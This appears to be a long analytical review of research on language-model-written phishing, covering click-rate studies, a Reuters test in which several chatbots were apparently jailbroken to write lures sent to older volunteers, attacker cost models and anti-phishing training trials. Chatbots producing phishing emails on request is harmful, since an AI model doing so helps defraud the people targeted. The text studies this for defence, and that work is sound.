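Heiding and colleagues themselves also rated the quality of the model's emails. They would have left 71 percent unchanged in 2024, compared with 25 percent in 2023. All the 2023 percentages are multiples of 25, so they could represent as few as four emails. The paper's discussion also compares that 25 percent with the 88 percent accuracy of the 2024 profiles, even though profile accuracy measures the research about people, not the quality of the emails.

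The preprint extends the trend in a straight line to predict results for 2025. Two yearly results always fit a straight line perfectly, so the fit provides no evidence about the next year.

### A test on older volunteers

A third experiment produced much lower click rates. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test on 108 older people that the researchers ran with the news agency Reuters. The volunteers came from a seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails.

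Reporters used five chatbots to generate dozens of emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive people. Each volunteer received one to three of these. The researchers sent 268 emails and recorded 12 successes, each from a different person.

The widely reported result is that 11 percent of the older volunteers clicked (12 of 108 people), but the click rate per email was 4.5 percent (12 of 268). Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* compares the 11 percent with a 5.8 percent success rate from the security company Proofpoint, based on millions of test emails that its clients sent to employees. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, so the comparable figure for the volunteers is 4.5 percent, which is slightly lower.

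Neither figure measures uplift, because chatbots wrote every email, leaving no others for comparison. The emails were also templates aimed at older people in general, with offers such as a discount programme, and did not use research about each recipient. The test therefore shows that chatbots can write generic lures that some older people click on, but not that those lures work better than ordinary scams or that older people are easier to deceive than younger ones.

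The link took the 12 people straight to an explanation of the study, so none of them had the chance to enter a password or send money, although Heiding and Lermen describe them as "compromised".

The results by chatbot need similar caution. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails sent, Grok got 3 from 83, and Claude got 1 from 22. ChatGPT got none from 33, and DeepSeek got none from 40. Reuters explains that the test was not designed to compare the chatbots. It used only nine different emails, so the differences could easily come from the particular offers that the reporters selected.

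### Why the university volunteers clicked so often

The university volunteers clicked on fully automated emails about five times as often as the German employees clicked on the model's personalised lures. Other kinds of email offer a rough way to separate the effect of the setting from that of the system. The German rates below are per delivered email, among employees with a web presence:

| Email | University volunteers | German employees | Ratio |
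|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model | 53.8% | 10.4% | 5.2 |
| Written by a human expert | 54.2% | 24.2% | 2.2 |
| Control or generic | 11.5% | 5.9% | 2.0 |

The volunteers also clicked about twice as often on the experts' emails and on the control or generic ones. This suggests that the people and the setting account for a factor of about two, and that the rest of the difference came from something that helped the automated emails in particular. The split is approximate, because the lures differed and the control rate is based on three clicks.

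Several differences in the setting could have produced that factor of two. The volunteers had chosen to respond to an offer from strangers, whereas the German staff had not volunteered, had regular phishing training and knew that a test was coming. Many volunteers also had a use for a research opportunity, while university employees already have jobs. One volunteer explained that they were looking for a job and had a relevant background.

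The automated emails had further advantages. GPT-4o researched the volunteers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails, whereas the German team used much smaller models. The volunteers had supplied facts that made them easier to find. They were also expecting targeted marketing emails, which probably made tailored lures seem less suspicious.

Volunteering alone doesn't explain high click rates, because the older people had volunteered too. Heiding and Lermen think that knowing about the study and receiving several emails within a few days may have made the older volunteers more cautious. What people expect to receive may therefore matter more than whether they volunteered. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of the volunteers to expect targeted emails and telling the other half only that the study is about how they use email.

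### How 54 percent became an industry statistic

Later accounts usually left out the number of volunteers and the experts' result. An infographic for Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2025) gives click rates of 54 percent for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12 percent for "standard attempts" without naming a study. An endnote attributes the data to Microsoft's incident response team unless otherwise stated, so readers could easily assume Microsoft measured the click rates.

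The figures almost certainly come from Heiding and colleagues. Both percentages match, and PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes Microsoft's report as saying that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, the same estimate as in the 2024 preprint.

The comparison's meaning shifted as other companies and news sites repeated it. Paubox, an email security company, described the 12 percent as the rate for emails "written manually", and PC Gamer's headline contrasted AI phishing with "human ones". But the 12 percent is the rate for one adapted spam email, and the expert emails, which people also wrote, got 54 percent.

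The training company KnowBe4, in *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email*, presented the two rates as "industry data" about AI-generated phishing in general. According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), the software company Kaseya used the same two figures to explain the spread of AI among attackers. AI CERTs, which offers AI certifications, treated Microsoft's 54 percent as a separate observation drawn from trillions of signals, although it probably came from the same experiment as the other two figures.

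Reuters also attributed the earlier results to ChatGPT, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the emails, and Carrier Management (2025) reprinted the mistake. That error matters to anyone comparing models, but leaving out the sample size matters more. The claim that AI makes phishing 4.5 times as effective is based on 17 clicks, 14 in one group of 26 volunteers and 3 in another.

In the incidents that Microsoft itself investigated, attackers got in through phishing in 8 percent of cases in the 2024 financial year and 6 percent in 2025. A separate category for other social engineering rose from 8 to 10 percent. These shares also depend on how often attackers break in by other means, so they can't show whether people had become more likely to click on a phishing email.

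## Turning click rates into attacker gain

An attacker who wants money cares more about what each success costs than about the share of recipients who click. A language model can therefore help an attacker a great deal even if its lures are less convincing than handwritten ones. In the German field experiment, the researcher's lures got more than twice as many clicks per email as the model's, but each lure took seven minutes of skilled work.

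### What a lure costs

The German system produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of renting such a processor at $2 an hour, or about $100 for the run, and spent another $20 on web searches. The total comes to just under three cents per email. Almost 60 percent of the computing time went on research.

The system took about 45 seconds per email, roughly nine times as fast as the researcher. This comparison understates how much time the attacker saves, because the attacker can do something else while the system runs, or rent ten processors and finish in an afternoon.

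Heiding and colleagues report that each automated email cost about four cents, while producing one by hand took 34 minutes. They timed themselves on four targets, and spent about 23 minutes on research and 10 on writing. Their figure is much higher than seven minutes because they tried to gather as much information as their tool did. They never sent emails made this way to the volunteers in their experiment, so there is no click rate for the 34-minute method.

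The German click rates can be turned into a cost per click by putting a price on the researcher's time. Heiding and colleagues use two hourly wages for attackers: $2.25, roughly the world average, and $34.55, the US average. They also add one cent per email for web domains, because spam filters tend to flag a domain after about 100 emails and a new one costs about $1. With those prices, and the click rates among employees with a web presence, the results are:

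| Lure | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.01 | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Personalised by the model | $0.04 | 10.4% | $0.39 |
| Personalised by the researcher, world wage | $0.27 | 24.2% | $1.12 |
| Personalised by the researcher, US wage | $4.04 | 24.2% | $16.67 |

Using the model instead of tailoring lures by hand cuts the cost per click by about two-thirds at the world wage and by 98 percent at the US wage. An attacker who already writes personalised lures would gain a lot from switching, despite the model's lower click rate.

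The generic lure costs even less per click. An email tailored by the model costs four times as much as a generic one but got only 1.8 times as many clicks. An attacker with an endless supply of addresses would get more clicks for the same money by sending generic emails.

Tailoring makes more sense when targets are limited, such as when the attacker wants to get into one particular company. Each extra click from the model's tailoring costs about 66 cents. Having a person write the lures instead brings in further clicks, each costing about $1.70 at the world wage or $29 at the US wage. Whether any of these clicks is worth its cost depends on how much money a click earns the attacker.

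### A model of the attacker's profit

Heiding and colleagues estimate this with a simple economic model. It gives the attacker's profit per hour, over and above what an ordinary job would pay:

profit per hour = (p × q × m − C) ÷ t − w

| Term | Meaning | Value for the fully automated emails |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the recipient clicks | 53.8% |
| q | Chance that a click leads to a payoff | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% |
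| m | Payoff from a successful attack | $136 |
| C | Computing and domain costs per email | $0.05 |
| t | Attacker's time per email, in hours | 1/60 (one minute) |
| w | Hourly wage the attacker gives up | $2.25 or $34.55 |

With the middle value of q and the world wage, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Expected revenue per email: 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72
2. After costs of $0.05: $1.67
3. At one email per minute: $1.67 × 60 ≈ $100 an hour
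4. After the wage of $2.25: about $98 an hour

The 53.8 percent click rate comes from a group of 26 volunteers. With the German employees' click rate of 10.0 percent instead, revenue is 32 cents per email, or 27 cents after costs. That is about $16 an hour, or about $14 after the wage.

An extra $14 an hour would still attract someone who could otherwise earn $2.25. But an American on the average wage would be about $18 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job. With the lowest value of q, even the attacker on the world wage would lose slightly.

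### Where the model is weakest

The result depends heavily on the one minute the attacker spends per email, which Heiding and colleagues assume rather than measure. Elsewhere they say that full automation removes all manual work. If the attacker spent 30 seconds per email, the hourly profit would rise from $98 to about $198, and it would grow without limit as the time approached zero.

The same problem distorts the comparison with other lures. The model counts 15 minutes of work for every control email, which leaves the attacker about 80 cents an hour worse off than in a job at the world wage. But an attacker writes a bulk lure once and sends it to thousands of people. If those 15 minutes covered 1,000 emails, the same formula would give a profit of more than $1,400 an hour, compared with $98 for the automated system.

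It also counts 30 minutes of writing time for every expert email, although all 24 people in that group got the same text. Spread over the group, the half hour comes to 75 seconds per person. The experts' profit then rises from the reported $1.20 an hour to about $80. A single text might get fewer clicks from a more varied audience, but the time spent writing it should still be counted only once.

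Their widely repeated estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from the same model. A ratio of profits is also unstable when one of them is close to zero. Based on the hourly profits in their table at the world wage, automation is about 36 times as profitable as expert work when q has its highest value, and about 80 times when q has its middle value. At the lowest value, expert work loses money, so the ratio has no meaning.

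Profit per 1,000 recipients is a more useful measure, because it doesn't depend on how many seconds the attacker spends on each email. These figures use the middle value of q and leave out labour, which is a small cost for both kinds of lure:

| Click rates from | Generic or control | Personalised by a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| University volunteers | $359 | $1,671 | 4.7 |
| German employees with a web presence | $177 | $292 | 1.65 |

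At the German click rates, an attacker with a fixed list of targets earns 65 percent more if a model tailors the emails. At the lowest value of q, the advantage is smaller, and the attacker earns $45 with model tailoring compared with $38 without it.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates of q for phishing, so they used values from legitimate marketing. These are the shares of visitors to commercial websites who go on to do what the site's owner wants: 0.6 percent in real estate, 7.9 percent in food and drink, and 2.35 percent for the median industry. The rate for phishing could be higher, since someone who has been deceived once may be easy to deceive again, or lower, since some people realise their mistake as soon as the page opens.

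The model's use of the same q for every lure matters even more for measuring uplift. If people who clicked on a tailored email were half as likely to lose money as people who clicked on a generic one, the German figure of $292 would fall to about $126, less than the generic lure earns. Nobody has measured whether that happens.

The payoff of $136 is an average from security vendors, and Heiding and colleagues accept that a single success could bring in from $10 to more than $10,000. Targeted attacks may pay far better. Czybik and colleagues cite a claim by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of breaches. This may be partly because attackers choose valuable targets for spear phishing. If so, an attacker who used a model to write to everyone on a staff list wouldn't get the same return.

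The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues say this omission probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. If each successful attack took an extra hour of work, the $98 would fall to about $55.

Finally, Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. They calculate that an attacker would need to target 9,878 people to recover this cost with the middle value of q. At the German click rate, the number rises to about 69,000. They also say that automation overtakes expert work at around 5,000 recipients, whatever the value of q, but according to the figures in their table, that point is above 15,000.

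However, these calculations use an American engineer's salary for the developer and the world average wage for the phisher. A developer on the phisher's wage would cost only $585, and a criminal who bought or copied a finished tool might pay less.

### From emails sent to accounts lost

The value q combines several steps that researchers can examine separately. For an attack on passwords, the chain is:

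accounts lost = emails sent × share delivered × share who click × share of clickers who submit a valid login × share of those logins that get the attacker in

The last factor covers any authentication beyond the password. The example below takes its delivery rate and click rates from the German experiment. It assumes that a third of clickers submit a valid login, which is between the rates at which clickers entered data in NIST's security token exercise (about 24 percent) and in response to the model's emails at San Antonio (44 percent). The final 30 percent is invented.

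| Step | Personalised by the model | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delivered (96%) | 960 | 960 |
| Clicked (10.4% and 5.9%) | 100 | 56 |
| Submitted a valid login (one-third) | 33 | 19 |
| Account lost (30%) | 10 | 6 |

Personalisation costs the organisation about four extra accounts for every 1,000 emails. Changing one factor at a time shows how uncertain the total of 10 is:

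| Factor | Range | Accounts lost to personalised lures |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 50–96% | 5–10 |
| Clicked | 10.4–53.8% | 10–52 |
| Submitted a valid login | 24–44% | 7–13 |
| Login gets the attacker in | 1–100% | 0.3–33 |

Authentication is the largest unknown, because a stolen password may be enough for an attacker at one organisation and almost useless at another. The range for click rates is also wide, but it comes from two very different groups of people, and an organisation can narrow it by testing its own staff.

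If authentication stops the same share of stolen logins in both groups, stronger authentication shrinks the number of extra compromised accounts towards zero but leaves the ratio between the two lures at 1.8. The ratio would change if people who clicked on tailored lures submitted their logins at a different rate from those who clicked on generic ones. The German experiment didn't measure those rates.

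The value of an account is also hard to estimate. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, criminals who sell access to organisations typically offer an ordinary user's account for about $700 and an administrator's for about $1,300. If one click in ten led to a lost account, as in the example, a click would be worth $70 at the lower price, compared with $3.20 in the model by Heiding and colleagues.

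That is probably much too high for most clicks. The prices are for offers that sellers thought worth advertising, which often include a remote connection to the organisation's network. A buyer also needs only one way in, so ten accounts at the same university are unlikely to sell for ten times as much as one.

### What incident data can add

Records of real attacks include the steps that experiments leave out. The summary edition of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers October 2024 to November 2025, reports that phishing was the first step in 16 percent of breaches, the same as the year before. If language models had greatly increased the success of phishing, one might expect that share to have grown.

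Attackers were using models for phishing in this period. Verizon worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to classify what 793 malicious users had asked for help with. Of the requests about getting into a target's systems, 44 percent involved phishing. Verizon suggests that this help may not be making attacks on organisations more successful, although it may have made a difference to fraud against individuals, which the study doesn't cover.

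The steady 16 percent is weak evidence for that because, like Microsoft's figures, it also depends on how common other kinds of attack are. If models raised the number of phishing breaches from 16 to 24 while other breaches rose from 84 to 126, phishing would still account for 16 percent. Other methods did grow in Verizon's data, where exploiting software vulnerabilities was the first step in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent.

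Counting breaches instead of shares wouldn't solve the problem, because Verizon also added contributors and collected more data in bulk. It also began listing pretexting, in which the attacker deceives the victim through a live exchange, as a separate first step. That change alone lowered the share for stolen credentials from 16 to 13 percent.

Other collections of incidents give a different ranking. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), which draws on cases that the security company's response team handled, found that phishing was again the most common way for attackers to get in. The two sources cover different victims and months, so the contrast doesn't show that phishing surged in early 2026.

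Reports from AI developers show what attackers ask for, but not whether the resulting attacks succeed. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Phishing activity fell by 8.6 percent from the first half of the period to the second. Attackers may have lost interest or moved to other companies' models. They may also have become better at avoiding detection, since a request for a phishing email can look just like a request for an ordinary one.

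The sample also leans towards programmers. Four-fifths of the banned users had misused Claude Code, a tool for writing software, and 560 of the 832 had worked on malware. Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score but warn that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The FBI's complaint figures cover the individual victims whom Verizon leaves out. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI data to report that phishing rose by more than 200 percent between 2019 and 2023. Complaints about phishing and spoofing then fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025 (Strozniak, 2026, *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*).

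This fall of about a third came while language models were becoming much more capable, but it doesn't show that fewer people were deceived. Many people who receive a phishing email never report it, and some who lose money may report the crime that followed rather than the phishing. Complaints about identity theft, one such crime, rose from 21,403 in 2024 to 31,675 in 2025.

The answer is no clearer from data on losses. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that total losses rose by 26 percent in 2025, to $20.9 billion. Phishing and spoofing complaints accounted for $215 million, about 1 percent of the total. The average was about $1,100 per complaint, but people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain.

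In its report on 2025, the FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the AI-related category also includes faked audio and video.

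The bureau says the AI totals may be too low. Victims can report AI involvement only if they notice or suspect it, and a well-written email gives little sign of who or what wrote it. The count could also be too high as a measure of uplift, because some of the criminals would have stolen the money without a model. To estimate either error, investigators would need to know how many lures the attackers sent with and without a model, and how many of each kind succeeded. Breach reports and complaint forms don't record these numbers.

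## Testing whether training protects against personalised lures

Most large employers train their staff to recognise phishing. If that training works against personalised lures, it could offset some of what an attacker gains from a language model. Small early experiments suggested that a short lesson could nearly halve the number of people who click. Later trials with thousands of employees found much smaller benefits or none. Those trials sent each lure to many people without personalising it.

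### The hopeful start

Embedded training grew out of experiments at Carnegie Mellon University between 2007 and 2009. The idea was that people ignore security advice in an ordinary email but will read it just after falling for a lure. Kumaraguru's doctoral thesis, *PhishGuru* (2009), describes a laboratory test in which 30 people played an office worker dealing with 19 emails.

In one laboratory test, ten participants received ordinary security notices. Nine clicked on a phishing email before the notices, and nine clicked on the last one afterwards. Another ten received embedded training, a comic strip about phishing that appeared when they clicked on a training email. All ten had clicked on the first phishing email, but only three clicked on the last. In a second laboratory test, 64 percent of people with embedded training recognised a phishing email a week later, compared with 7 percent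 of those without it.

A field test with 515 volunteers at the university followed. Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru give these click rates in *Results from "Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft"*:

| Group | Day 0 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained (343 people) | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Untrained (172 people) | 52.3% | 44.2% |

The gap after four weeks is about 20 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 28). The trained group was already 4 points lower on day 0, before the lesson could have helped, so the benefit may be nearer 16 points. Trained people clicked on links in genuine university emails about as often as the others, so they had not stopped clicking on links altogether.

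These volunteers had answered an invitation to help protect the campus from identity theft, so they were probably more willing than most people to read a lesson about it. Cranor also co-founded a company that sold the training.

### A first test at work

In *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues tried a similar lesson on 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. They sent three lures, in February, May and September 2011. People who clicked saw either a training page or a short notice that they had fallen for spear phishing.

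Among those who clicked on the first lure, 34 percent of the trained group and 36 percent of the others clicked on the second. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 points in favour of training to 6 points against it, so a modest benefit is still possible. The trial also measured only what the lesson added to the notice, which itself reminded people to be careful.

Across all employees, the click rate fell from 60 percent on the first lure to 32 percent on the second. Without a comparison group, this drop would have looked like a large effect of training. It more likely occurred because the first lure appeared to come from the company's own timecard system, while the second appeared to come from outside the company.

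Few people seem to have read the lesson. Some closed the page immediately because they thought it was part of the attack. After the third lure, the median viewing time was 27 to 38 seconds, depending on the version, but reading the whole page took more than a minute.

### Fifteen months with 14,733 employees

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a much larger trial, run with a company of more than 56,000 people, in which embedded training did worse than no training. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated lures to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. The lures imitated broad attacks on the company and were not tailored to individuals.

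The researchers randomly varied whether people who fell for a lure saw a training page, and whether the lures carried a warning. Each person belonged to one training group and one warning group, so the two halves of this table count the same clicks in different ways. The rates are approximate because they assume that the groups received equal numbers of emails:

| Condition | Clicks | Click rate |
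|---|---|---|
| No training page | 3,087 | 5.2% |
| Training page | 3,593 | 6.1% |
| No warning | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 3.3% |

The training group clicked 16 percent more often. It also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document), 27 percent more often. The click rates differed by less than one percentage point, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

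One possible reason is that the training page made people feel protected. In a questionnaire, 43 percent of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it.

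Warnings cut clicks by almost two-thirds, and detailed warnings that listed what was suspicious about the email did not do significantly better than a generic sentence. However, the company put these warnings only on its simulated lures, so employees could learn that a warning meant a fake email. That would not be true of a real filter, which sometimes flags genuine messages.

The trial also tested whether employees' reports could alert the company to phishing. The company added a reporting button to its email program, and participants used it to report 14,401 emails, including 11,035 of the simulated lures. About 10 percent of the reports on simulated lures arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months. People who used computers for a wide range of office work reported 22 percent of the lures they received,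 compared with 8 percent for those, such as shop staff, who mainly used one specialised program.

Of the emails employees reported, 68 percent were malicious or simulated phishing. Counting spam as a correct report raises the share to 79 percent. Automatic analysis handled most of the reported emails, leaving about 1.5 a day for the IT department to judge. In the last five months, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the company linked reports to 252 large campaigns containing 28,830 emails.

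Lain and colleagues also conclude that thanking people for correct reports encouraged them to report more. They assigned people to receive feedback at random, but in the analysis they counted people in the feedback group only if they had made at least one correct report, and moved those who had reported only legitimate emails into the comparison group. Frequent reporters are more likely to get at least one report right, so this sorting could have produced the difference even if feedback had no effect.

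### Lesson or reminder

In a later trial, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of embedded training helps. They sent three simulated lures over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and varied what happened after someone entered data. These four of the nine groups show the main comparisons. The percentages are shares of the people in each group who failed at least one test:

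| Response to a failed test | Failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 of 510 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 of 500 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email with a training link next morning | 146 of 534 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Email threatening compulsory training | 136 of 529 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

Immediate training reduced repeated failures but did not significantly reduce clicks. An email warning people that another failure would mean compulsory training, with a copy sent to their manager, worked at least as well, although it contained no instruction.

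The researchers conclude that training works as a reminder rather than through its content. Interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost all of those who had seen the training page said they had not gone through it, and those who had read it already knew the advice. One employee who had fallen for all three lures could still list the usual warning signs. The employees blamed the number of emails they had to process rather than a lack of knowledge.

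But no group received a reminder without a lesson or a threat, so fear of a manager's reaction may account for some of the effect. The finding that compulsory training did not help is weaker still, because only about 20 people in the threat-only group failed twice and had to take it. The delayed lesson also came with a seven-day deadline that supervisors enforced, which makes it a poor test of timing alone.

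Other employees were promised a box of chocolates for reporting a lure. They did not report significantly more, and several interviewees said that reporting was simply part of their job.

### A small gain at a hospital system

Ho and colleagues ran a trial with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, using ten lures and four versions of the embedded lesson. Averaged across the lures, 13.8 percent of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0 percent of the trained groups. The difference, calculated from unrounded rates, is 1.7 percentage points. UC San Diego described this as a 2 percent reduction in the likelihood of clicking, but relative to the untrained rate, the reduction is about 12 percent.

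That average includes many people who had not yet seen a lesson, because only those who clicked received one. Fewer than 10 percent clicked in the first month, but 56 percent had clicked at least once by the eighth month. The effect on people who saw a lesson may therefore have been larger than 1.7 points. An employer who introduces this kind of programme still gets the average effect across its staff.

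The hospital's compulsory annual course did not appear to help either. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

One result from the trial was more encouraging. Among people assigned an interactive lesson, which asked questions about an example email, those who had completed one had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. For someone with a 15 percent chance of clicking, that would be a drop to about 12.5 percent.

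The researchers assigned the lesson at random, but employees decided whether to finish it, and conscientious people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to check a link. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed a static page did not do better, which would be surprising if conscientiousness explained everything. However, finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing a static page required only a click at the bottom, so the people who finished the interactive lesson may have been more careful to begin with.

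Self-selection could also explain an apparent harm from the training. Each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of clicking later. But employees could complete several lessons only by falling for several lures, so the most susceptible had the most chances to complete them.

### Training everyone in advance

Rozema and Davis tested lessons that employees took before any lure arrived, at a US financial technology firm. This avoids the problem of teaching only those who click. They analysed 12,511 people who completed the trial, each of whom received one simulated lure within three months of training:

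| Training | People | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Video lectures and a quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and interactive exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences is significant, but the untrained group was very small because regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone. Combining the trained groups gives a difference of 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from about 3.5 more clicks per 100 people to 2.1 fewer, so the result is compatible with a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

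Lures rated hard on the NIST Phish Scale got about twice as many clicks as those rated easy, a much larger difference than any between the training groups.

Rozema and Davis also checked whether the first report of a lure came before the first click. They report in their summary that it did in 36 to 55 percent of campaigns, counting each combination of lure and training group separately. Their detailed results instead give 53 percent overall, for the 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, and 29 to 75 percent by training group. With so few lures, neither set of figures shows whether training speeds up reporting. When a report did come first, it typically preceded the first click by about half an hour.

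### Why the results disagree

The strongest evidence in favour of workplace training comes from the Dutch ministry experiment by Baillon and colleagues, in which information emails cut clicks by roughly a fifth. Everyone in the group received the emails over the weeks before the test, which may have made them better reminders than a page seen only by people who had clicked months earlier.

Hillman and colleagues (2023) also found that click rates fell during a company's training programme. But as Ho and colleagues point out, that study had no true control group, so later lures may have been easier to spot. Siadati and colleagues, who analysed a company's past exercises, concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive lures, but their analysis relied on statistical adjustment because the company had not randomly withheld training from anyone.

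Even the randomised trials compared different things:

| Trial | Comparison group | Time between lures, or after training |
|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues | Saw no lesson | 2 to 28 days |
| Caputo and colleagues | Learned that they had failed | 3 to 4 months |
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | Saw no lesson | About 2 months on average |
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | Did not learn that they had failed | At least 2 weeks |
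| Ho and colleagues | Saw an error page | About a month |
| Rozema and Davis | Had not yet taken the course | Up to 3 months |

If training mainly reminds people to be careful, its effect should fade. That fits the large benefit over four weeks at Carnegie Mellon and the lack of a clear benefit over several months at Caputo's organisation, but it doesn't explain why the page in the 15-month trial seemed to do harm. Comparing separate trials also can't isolate the effect of time, because the people, lessons and lures differed too.

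The apparent effect of training can also depend on which outcome a trial measures. In the Swiss trial, immediate training had no significant effect on clicks but reduced the number of people who repeatedly entered data. Ho and colleagues measured only clicks, so they would have missed any benefit to people who clicked, became suspicious and left without entering data.

### What could carry over to personalised lures

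Much training teaches people to look for flaws that a language model can remove. The page that Caputo and colleagues used listed five signs of phishing: a mismatch between the sender's name and address, language errors, pressure to act quickly, a link whose text doesn't match its destination, and a feeling that something isn't right. A model can correct the language and drop the urgency. A message that mentions a real project is less likely to feel wrong. The mismatched address and link may remain, but an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account doesn't need a false address.

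Such training could backfire if people come to treat good spelling and a personal greeting as evidence that an email is genuine, but none of these trials tested that.

Checking a request through a second channel doesn't depend on how the email is written. For example, an employee who receives an email about a timecard can open the timecard system from a bookmark instead of using the link. Most of the non-clickers who remembered the timecard lure in Caputo's trial did this, so they didn't have to decide whether the email was fake.

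Getting people to check is difficult. An early version of the PhishGuru lesson advised people to phone the company that had supposedly written to them, and Kumaraguru notes that nobody in the studies did. Advice to check anything suspicious also fails if a lure arouses no suspicion. A firmer rule, such as confirming every change of bank details by phone, avoids that problem because the type of request triggers the check. Such a rule is practical for payments and passwords, but hardly for every seminar invitation, like those in many of the German lures.

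Reminders might also work against personalised lures, since they don't teach people to look for a particular flaw. But an alert person may still trust an email that fits their work.

The existing trials provide only indirect evidence. In an early field test at a Portuguese company, one group had a lesson on phishing in general and another had a lesson on spear phishing. Both groups clicked significantly less on a new lure two days later, according to Blair and colleagues. But the lures imitated messages from the company and apparently used no personal facts. The later lure also differed from the first, which could account for some of the fall.

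Results conflict on whether training helps more against hard lures than easy ones. At the financial firm, the difference between trained and untrained staff was 9 to 10 points more favourable to training for hard lures than for easy ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard lure, so the estimate is imprecise. At UC San Diego Health, the four lessons cut clicks on a weak lure about a login problem from 3.4 percent to between 1.0 and 1.3 percent. The most successful lure, about holiday policy, had a click rate of 31.0 percent in the untrained group and between 29.9 and 32.0 percent in the trained groups.

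None of these trials provides direct evidence about lures that a model has written from a public profile. Rozema and Davis leave training against AI-written phishing to future research. Staff in the German field experiment received such lures and had regular training, but there was no untrained group for comparison.

### A trial that would test it

The basic design needs four groups: trained or untrained people, receiving generic or personalised lures. Adding a second kind of training would test whether checking requests carries over better than looking for flaws. If it does, the click rates might look like this invented example:

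| Training | Generic lure | Personalised lure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 10% |
| Spotting flaws | 4% | 10% |
| Checking through a second channel | 4% | 6.7% |

Both kinds of training prevent a third of the clicks on generic lures, but only the second kind prevents a third of the clicks on personalised lures. A test that used only generic lures would make the two kinds of training look equally effective.

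To measure whether protection carries over, researchers compare the effect of training on the two kinds of lure. For the first two rows, training prevents 2 clicks per 100 generic lures and none per 100 personalised ones, so the trial has to detect a difference of 2 points between the effects. With 80 percent power and a two-sided 5 percent test, the number of people needed is:

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0384 + 0.0900 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 5,400 per group

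Four groups would therefore need about 21,500 people, more than took part in any of the trials above. Sending each person both kinds of lure, in random order and several weeks apart, would roughly halve that number. Assigning whole teams to the same training, so that colleagues don't pass on the lesson, would raise the number again.

The trial also needs training that already works against generic lures. If the training prevented only 1 click per 100 instead of 2, the trial would need about 22,000 people per group to show that this protection disappeared with personalised lures. Researchers should therefore test a promising programme, such as short lessons with frequent reminders, before running the full trial. A smaller trial could test only whether training helps against personalised lures. Detecting a fall in the click rate from 10 to 8 percent would take about 3,200 people in each of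 two groups.

To measure what the lesson itself adds, researchers should give the untrained group a brief reminder that phishing exists. An employer deciding whether to buy a whole programme would also want a group that receives nothing. Where the law requires training, researchers can delay it for the untrained group until after the test, as Rozema and Davis did.

Everyone in the trial should have a usable public profile. The same model should write many different lures of both kinds, using the same types of sender and request for each. The researchers should send some lures within two weeks of training and others after three months to see how quickly any protection fades.

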